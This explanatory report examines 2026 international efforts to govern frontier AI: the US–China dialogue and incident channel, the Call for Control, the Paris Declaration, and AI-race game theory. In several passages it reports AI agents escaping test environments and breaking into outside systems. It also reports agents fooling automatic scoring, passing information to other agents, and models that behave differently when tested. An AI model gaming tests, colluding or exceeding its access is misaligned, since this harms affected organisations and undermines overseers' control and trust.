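President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American media reported that the agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state actors, but The Wire China noted that neither government had confirmed this.

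The diplomats and security officials who had run the Geneva talks no longer led on AI. Researchers at Fudan University, citing Reuters, wrote that both countries' trade negotiators now coordinated the subject. The researchers thought this was practical because the trade teams had met often and had a fairly stable channel. They also expected the discussion to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. A real drawback is that trade negotiators can easily find time for AI alongside tariffs and farm exports, but probably know little about how a model escapes from a test environment.

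In July, before the next summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda. It also reported distrust in China, where state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

The trade teams, led by the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, met in New York on 20 September. The official Chinese account, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), says in a single sentence that the teams discussed AI, without giving details. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

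Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The next day, he said publicly that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump, however, had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

### The two September texts

The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

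| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

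The texts match except in terminology and small details. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government, however, kept writing "AI". This makes little difference as long as Washington uses its term for all AI. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than humans, which would exclude an ordinary agent that broke into a bank. A government could use that narrower meaning to justify not reporting such a break-in.

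The governments disagree more seriously about whether the talks should lead to common rules for AI. China presents the talks as a start on such rules. A Chinese spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. The United States has said the talks must not lead to them. Michael Kratsios of the White House responded to the September agreement by repeating his warning against global governance.

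### What the governments left undefined

To see what is missing, suppose the test model from Tallow AI, the invented San Francisco company, had broken into a software firm in Chengdu instead of Lyon.

The American and Chinese governments would first have to decide whether the break-in counts as an incident. Neither September text defines the term. Under the original American proposal, a theft of patient records from one firm might not qualify, because it hardly threatens national security. By November, Bessent was speaking of "serious incidents", which is broader but no more precise. Presumably the government whose company caused the problem would decide whether it was serious, and would have an interest in saying it was not. Open-weight models make this harder. If criminals in a third country use a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether China would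 have anything to report, or would even know about the attack.

Someone then has to send an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The US Treasury negotiated the channel, but it does not normally investigate AI accidents. The American official on duty would also have to know about the break-in, and Tallow has no general duty to report it to the federal government.

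The texts set no time limit for warnings. Bessent wanted them to be prompt. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had entered, which many people would call prompt, but that is a long time for a Chinese security agency that has found an intruder operating from American servers and does not know why.

The last gap is what a government may withhold. Engineers in Chengdu would want to know which flaw the model used, what it copied and whether it left anything running. American officials might refuse to describe a flaw that also exists in Chinese military networks, or to reveal how capable an unreleased model is. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Even a very short message, such as "One of our companies' models is in this firm's network, and it is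 an accident", would help, because it would answer the most urgent question while giving away few secrets.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he planned to use the November talks to exchange good practice with China on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. The two sides would also try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was apparently not yet working. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen dialogue would create it, and the Chinese news site ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to build it with China.

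Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit and three days after Washington tightened restrictions on chip sales to China. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Because the guardrails are undefined, the agreement does not oblige anyone to do anything.

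Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, in a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But he was recounting a conversation, and he moved between "any military decisions" and "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the broader version but probably not the narrower one. That same week, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

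In these accounts, neither Trump nor Bessent said that the Dialogue had met or that the channel had opened, and it was still unclear on 6 December whether either had happened. The governments could argue that they had kept their promise either way, because they had promised only an "exchange" by or in November. IANS had suggested in September that this might refer to the leaders' own meeting. If that meeting counts, the deadline did not require experts to meet.

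### What a hotline can do

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is useful, partly because the actual hotline was more modest than its popular image.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to encode, send, decode and translate. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. Each side typed messages in its own language instead of speaking, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of a mistake by an interpreter. Each government agreed to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

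A hotline lets one government explain its actions before the other has to guess at them. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading there to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have seen the warplanes moving and not known why. AI incidents could require similar messages. If the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website had entered a Chinese ministry's website instead, officials in Beijing would have had good reason to suspect American spies.

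But either side can ignore a call on a hotline. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. The September summit may help a little, as the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

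A government also cannot be sure that a message sent over a hotline is true. An intelligence agency that had deliberately broken into a foreign network could blame an escaped AI model. To check that claim, the receiving government would need evidence, such as the records of AI agents' actions that Delangue wanted companies to share.

The Cold War hotline also did not limit nuclear weapons. The two superpowers' combined arsenals roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s. The duty to report accidents came from a separate agreement in 1971, when the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. In 1988 they added a duty to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The United States and China have announced a line for AI but no equivalent of these rules.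 Such rules would also be harder to write for AI, because private companies run most frontier models, whereas governments own nuclear weapons and know where they are.

### A first step, or talk in place of limits?

Most supporters of the channel concede that it is limited. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a China researcher there, proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either side. He suggested studying how to build test environments that contain a model, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports both proposals. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization,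 a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make relations more durable than a friendship between two leaders would.

Supporters of cooperation also doubt that the two countries can agree on limits yet. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that they would have to build confidence gradually before agreeing on red lines or restrictions on releasing models. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations.

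The opposing worry is that leaders can point to a dialogue whenever someone asks them for limits. Max Tegmark made a similar complaint about the autonomous weapons talks. The best evidence for this worry comes from the Trump administration. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said after Shenzhen that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

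Precedents are mixed on whether a hotline would lead to limits on AI or replace them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, so a hotline need not replace limits. But those governments had been negotiating a test ban for years and wanted one, while the Trump administration does not want limits on AI. The Geneva talks of 2024 are a less encouraging precedent. They stopped before they could lead to limits or give anyone much of an excuse to avoid them.

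The channel is still worth having, because a misread accident between these two countries could be very dangerous, and there is no sign that Washington would accept stricter rules if the channel did not exist. Whether it becomes a first step depends on practical details that the governments could settle without much trust: a short list of incidents to report, a named office on each side, a deadline in hours and a regular test message. Sheehan and Chan hoped the November meeting would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, and Chan thought both were feasible. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

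## What can other governments agree without Washington and Beijing?

In the autumn of 2026, governments published two statements on frontier AI that neither the United States nor China signed. The Call for Control, published in September, asks for mandatory testing before release and raises the idea of an international institution. The Paris Declaration, published in November, adds promises by developers. Neither statement is legally binding. The signatories have some power over developers because they buy AI, test it and make machines that chip factories need, but neither statement commits them to use that power.

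### What prompted the initiatives

Until 2026, loss of control was mostly a prediction. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In OpenAI's case, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026). Some agents risked failing their own tasks to pass information to others. An AI system can therefore break into a company in pursuit of a better test score, without being hostile to people.

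Warnings from inside the industry also had an effect. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Norway can regulate its own arms makers, but it has no frontier AI developer to regulate. Støre was already in close contact with leaders abroad.

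### The Call for Control

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control in New York on 21 September. Stubb told Politico that he was worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents, and lethal attacks with AI-controlled weapons. The leaders made three requests, each to a different audience.

The leaders asked companies for "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and for the access evaluators need to assess the risks. But if a company makes testing mandatory for itself, it can change that rule later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Only a legislature or regulator can impose a rule that the company cannot change, and the leaders did not promise such a rule.

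Testing before release also would not have prevented the incidents behind the Call, because those happened during tests. More testing gives models more chances to escape, unless developers contain them better. A good safety protocol would cover containment, but the leaders did not specifically ask for containment.

Governments and regional organisations were asked to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to evaluation they can trust. The signatories could start on this without waiting for anyone else, but they set no date.

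The most ambitious request was for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". None of the summit declarations had gone that far, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the initiative. But governments could explore the idea for years without creating the institution. They would also need to agree on thresholds, which they had failed to do after the Seoul summit.

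The Call does not create a legal duty to test models. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, signed it, but his signature placed no new legal requirements on Canadian developers such as Cohere. Canada's parliament would have to pass a law to do that, for instance one that bans the sale of a frontier model until an approved tester has examined it. Developers that sell in Germany or Spain already had testing duties under the EU's AI Act. Politicians who want a Canadian testing law can still use the Call as evidence that the prime minister supports mandatory tests.

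The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, as well as European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. France joined on 23 September, the day it chaired the Security Council's briefing on AI, and two days later the official list had 26 countries. Perspektif noted that Britain, Italy, Poland, the United States and China were still missing, and that von der Leyen's signature did not commit every EU country. Japan and India had not signed by 22 September either, according to Stanciuc.

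### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. Official pages list different signatories to the joint declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch government's later list, dated 10 November, has nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

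The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They want the Network to help make test results comparable and accessible in more countries. They also agreed to publish findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. A government like Sierra Leone's could then compare models without testing each one itself.

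Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". This is the best clause in the declaration, because it covers the stage at which the agents escaped in 2026. In practice, a developer would need to be able to stop an agent's processes, cut its network connection and cancel its passwords, quickly and without the agent's cooperation. But the developers promised only to have the mechanisms, and named no event that would oblige them to use them.

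The signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, including early signs of serious harm. If they shared early signs, the warnings could cover near misses, which most reporting laws leave out.

The trouble is in the qualifying phrases.

| Subject | Qualifying phrase | What it allows |
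|---|---|---|
| Publishing test findings | "non-sensitive" | Signatories can withhold what they consider sensitive |
| Strict compliance with safety standards | "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | Where authorities have set or recognised no standards, there is nothing to comply with |
| Support for independent evaluation | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | A developer can carry on as before |
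| Shutdown mechanisms | "within their control" | Copies that other people have downloaded are excluded |
| Sharing incident reports | "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" | Nobody has to send a particular report to anyone |
| A cooperation mechanism | "exploring whether" it "would help" | The signatories can decide that it would not |

If Tallow AI, the fictional company whose model broke into a software firm in Lyon, had signed, it would have promised to be able to stop the model. But it would have had no deadline for telling the firm about the break-in, and the French government would not have known which office at Tallow to call.

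In a promise with fewer qualifications, governments "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for employees and others who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. Outsiders can easily check whether a government has such a channel, although the promise sets no deadline. A French channel could keep a San Francisco worker's name secret, but it could do much less to stop an American employer from firing that worker if the name came out.

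The declaration has no review date and no consequence for a breach. The Dutch version and the one published by the Élysée list verification among urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word. This makes little practical difference, because no version specifies who would verify what.

### Who stayed away, and what critics said

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The Dutch list also does not include Amazon, xAI, any Chinese developers, Germany or the European Commission, although the last two had backed the Call for Control. At least six of the nine governments in the Paris group had joined the Call for Control by late September, but the two groups differ considerably.

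Google's absence is a serious gap, since it builds some of the world's most capable models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises to foreign governments under a declaration that their own government had declined to join. Those promises are probably the declaration's main accomplishment, and the 26 countries could not have achieved the same thing by signing alone. The companies must still obey American law, though. If Washington barred them from showing a model to foreign testers, the promises they made in Paris would not get the testers access.

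CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc noted that it has no shared risk limits, which makes it weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, under which companies at least had to set their own. Macron wrote after the meeting that everyone had made commitments on independent public evaluation, on sharing alerts after serious incidents and on developers' responsibility. He listed the subjects accurately but made the commitments sound firmer than they are. CeSIA's criticism of the text seems right. The signatories could answer it by agreeing on a deadline for reporting incidents and a list of events that require a shutdown.

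### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring Washington and Beijing back in. In September, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he hoped to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported the same aim after the Paris meeting. On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

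The subjects of the G20 compact are close to those of the Call and the Paris Declaration, but the membership would be new, because the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia. The G20 normally works by consensus, so any of them can hold out for a weaker text. In 2019, it adopted AI principles that both Washington and Beijing could accept, but these were broad and non-binding, and a similar compact would add little.

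The G20 also went ahead without its most powerful member in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and the leaders who attended adopted a declaration anyway. Britain could do the same in 2027 if it preferred a strong text with fewer signatures. It would have to decide fairly early, because negotiators who spend a year seeking wording everyone can accept will have no stronger draft ready if they fail.

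In a statement of 12 November, published by the UK government, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between their AI testing bodies and to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce international cooperation. The statement explicitly creates no rights or obligations.

Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law. Waiting could spare companies two sets of rules. But it also lets any government that blocks the Compact delay British law, and Britain would be more persuasive abroad if its own law already required what it was asking others to accept.

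### What a coalition could do alone

The signatories' most direct power is over access to their markets. Governments could pass matching laws barring companies from selling a frontier model until an approved laboratory has tested it. If they accepted one another's tests, a developer would need to pass only once to sell in all their countries. Companies might welcome this, since the Paris signatories agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". The EU already sets conditions of sale, and the market covered would be considerably larger if Canada, Japan and Britain joined.

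Developers can respond to regulation by withholding their models from a market. In 2024, Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The US government can also retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital companies within days of President Trump breaking off trade talks over it. A group of large economies would be harder to pressure than one country, but only if its members stayed united.

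Governments could also use their buying power, which would be quicker because it needs no treaty and often no new law. For example, the nine Paris governments could put the same clause in every contract for a frontier model, requiring the supplier to report any escape from a test environment within 24 hours, including escapes by unreleased models. Unlike the declaration, a contract is enforceable, so a government could sue a supplier that failed to report an escape, or stop paying it. The clause would therefore create a real duty, which neither autumn text does. However, it would bind only companies that want government business, and a ministry that depends on a single supplier would have little leverage.

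The coalition is better at testing than its lack of frontier developers suggests. At least eight of the Network's ten members signed one or both texts, including Britain and Singapore, which have led the joint tests. That count includes the European Commission, whose president signed. These governments could examine any open-weight model, including Chinese ones, without permission. To examine closed models, they would need the developer's consent or a law like the EU's. Even a law might not be enough for an unreleased model in California or Beijing.

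A few governments are also considering whether to help build models of their own. In March 2026, the Canadian and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as "a foundational design principle", according to the Norwegian government (2026). A competitive model would make the coalition less dependent on American suppliers, but it would be extremely expensive and might add another entrant to a race that many of the signatories want to slow down.

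On paper, these governments' greatest power is their control over chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German firm Zeiss makes their optics. Both countries signed at least one of the texts, as did Japan, another major equipment supplier. The Netherlands has already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but under American pressure.

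Using the same power against Washington would be much harder. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate directly. Stopping new deliveries would take years to affect AI much, because existing factories would keep running, and it would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt a developer in California. Many of the coalition's members also want closer ties with Washington. Norway, which co-wrote the Call for Control, has joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative. In the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, the country's trade minister said the cooperation would strengthen Norway's security. A threat to cut off chip equipment would therefore not be very believable.

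### Is it worth going ahead without them?

The main objection is that a coalition without the United States and China cannot control most of the danger. It cannot stop a training run or inspect a data centre in either country, and it cannot assure either power that the other is holding back. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raised this doubt the day after the Call's launch. Powers outside a new institution could also target it. The International Criminal Court has more than 120 member states, but the United States and China never joined, and in 2025 Washington imposed sanctions on its judges and chief prosecutor.

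A coalition without the United States could also make American officials less willing to accept a common rule later. They already suspect that foreign AI rules are a way to restrain American companies, and such a coalition could convince them that they are right.

Supporters can reply that some useful measures don't need the two powers. If a hospital in Lyon and a ministry in Nairobi notice the same intruder, they can warn each other whether or not the developer's government cooperates. The coalition could also prepare a detailed agreement for others to join when their politics change. American policy on AI at the UN reversed between 2024 and 2026. After a serious accident, governments might want a rule within weeks, and they would be more likely to adopt a good one if somebody had already written and tested it.

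That argument works only if the coalition writes something detailed. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris text, yet nine governments still settled for "where appropriate" and "exploring whether". They may have been trying to keep the companies on board and let the United States join later, which are reasonable aims for a first meeting. But the signatories have not yet agreed on a deadline for warning one another, and they cannot blame an American or Chinese veto for that.

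## Why is there no binding global rule for frontier AI?

There is no binding global rule mainly because the United States does not want one. Its leaders fear that the country would lose its lead over China under a common rule, and a rule that left out the country with the most frontier developers would miss much of the danger. Slow procedures, secrecy and disagreement about what the problem is would also make agreement harder, but governments have overcome such obstacles before when the great powers wanted a deal.

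### When racing pays

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain the rivalry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that are both trying to build AI far more capable than humans. Each state either races or restrains itself, which makes its development slower but safe. If a racing state wins, the model assumes a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and ruins both countries. This figure is based on surveys of AI experts, who disagree widely.

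Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both know fairly well what it takes to win. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82% of the time. The payoffs below are calculated from the model's formulas and rounded. A guaranteed safe win is worth 100, a safe loss is worth 0, and in this table a catastrophe is worth −100 to each state.

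| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A 50, B 50 | A 6, B 57 |
| State A races | A 57, B 6 | A 28, B 28 |

Two states, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma when each must choose between racing to develop frontier AI and restraining itself. A state that races alone has a 69% chance of a safe win and a 12% chance of a catastrophe, which gives it a score of 57 (69 minus 12). If B restrains itself, A scores 57 by racing and 50 by restraining itself. If B races, A scores 28 by racing and 6 by restraining itself. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and score 28, although both would have scored 50 if they had restrained themselves.

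Now suppose a catastrophe costs 500, and nothing else changes.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A 50, B 50 | A -43, B 8 |
| State A races | A 8, B -43 | A -33, B -33 |

If A expects B to hold back, A now prefers to hold back too, because that gives A 50 rather than 8. But if A expects B to race, A still races, because racing gives it -33 and holding back gives it -43. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is best for both states and neither wants to break it, but each needs assurance that the other will hold back.

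The two tables use the same chances of winning and of catastrophe, and differ only in how bad the states believe a catastrophe would be. Under these assumptions, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the loss from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above roughly 8.9 times, a state does best to restrain itself whatever its rival does. But a leader who thinks racing brings the same speed with only a 1% risk of catastrophe is back in the prisoner's dilemma, even if the loss from a catastrophe is 500.

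The American government's public statements suggest that it believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it treated winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In November 2026, President Trump described AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements".

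*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that this gets the payoffs wrong, because racing greatly increases catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and winning might not let a country dominate the losers. The second point matters a lot in the model. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of the prize, the harm from a catastrophe has to be only about 0.8 times the value of the prize before mutual restraint becomes stable. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, Yoshua Bengio also thinks an agreement is in every country's rational interest.

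These arguments show that a race is not inevitable, but not that leaders will stop racing. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model treats each country as a single rational actor, although presidents also have to win elections. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper cites the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

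### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It has loosened and tightened the rules several times, most recently tightening them three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that developers have already published would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, so the draft is partly a safety measure.

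Export controls make an agreement harder because they widen the gap between the United States and China, and the country that is behind would stay behind if both stopped. In the same model, suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides make the same choice. The weaker state then accepts mutual restraint only if the harm from a catastrophe is about 3.6 times the value of the prize, compared with 1.6 times when the two states are equally strong. Chinese officials also have reason to suspect that an American safety proposal is another way to hold China back.

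Supporters of export controls can reply that a bigger lead gives American developers time to be careful, and in the model the leader does become more willing to pause. But Trump has cited the lead as something to protect from new guardrails, not as a reason to slow down. A better reply is that the controls give Washington leverage. It could offer to sell China more chips in return for restraint, although the chips would help China race if it then cheated. The Cold War arms talks showed that export controls need not rule out an agreement.

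### The American position

Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). American officials had taken the same position at the UN in September. Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

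*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has little incentive to constrain its AI companies through a treaty, because it can regulate them at home if it chooses. But a treaty that China kept could also restrain Chinese developers, which American law cannot do.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord describes four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

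The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They made this second promise in direct response to the break-ins of 2026. Trump said he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

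The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The audit requirement goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies could say that no outsiders took part. But the companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, and foreign governments have no role, even though the break-ins affected organisations abroad.

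The signatories disagree about what the Accord is for. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The Accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it does not rule out stricter rules, which voters might support. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

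Even a US president who wanted a treaty would have to get it through the Senate. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve it, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 it rejected a convention on disability rights, although 61 senators voted for it.

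The Senate does approve some treaties. In 2022, 69 senators voted for the Kigali Amendment, which limits certain refrigerant gases and had strong support from American manufacturers. OpenAI's recent call for shared thresholds suggests that AI companies might support a treaty too. A president can also join some agreements without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2016, but the next president can easily leave them, as Donald Trump did.

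### Which problem should a rule solve?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The speakers had different problems in mind. Supporters of the Call for Control worry about catastrophes, while others are more concerned about harm that is already happening. In December 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent. A limit on training the largest models would not help the people in those images.

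Many developing countries worry most about being left out. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported a fund to build AI skills and pointed out that AI infrastructure depends on minerals such as cobalt, which gives the country something to bargain with. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, rejected an approach that starts from risk: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

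Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". His worry is reasonable, because if governments froze development today, American and Chinese companies would have the best models and everyone else would be their customers.

Developing countries also disagree with one another. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to help shape the rules. India defended each nation's right to build its own models and decide how to use them. Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents.

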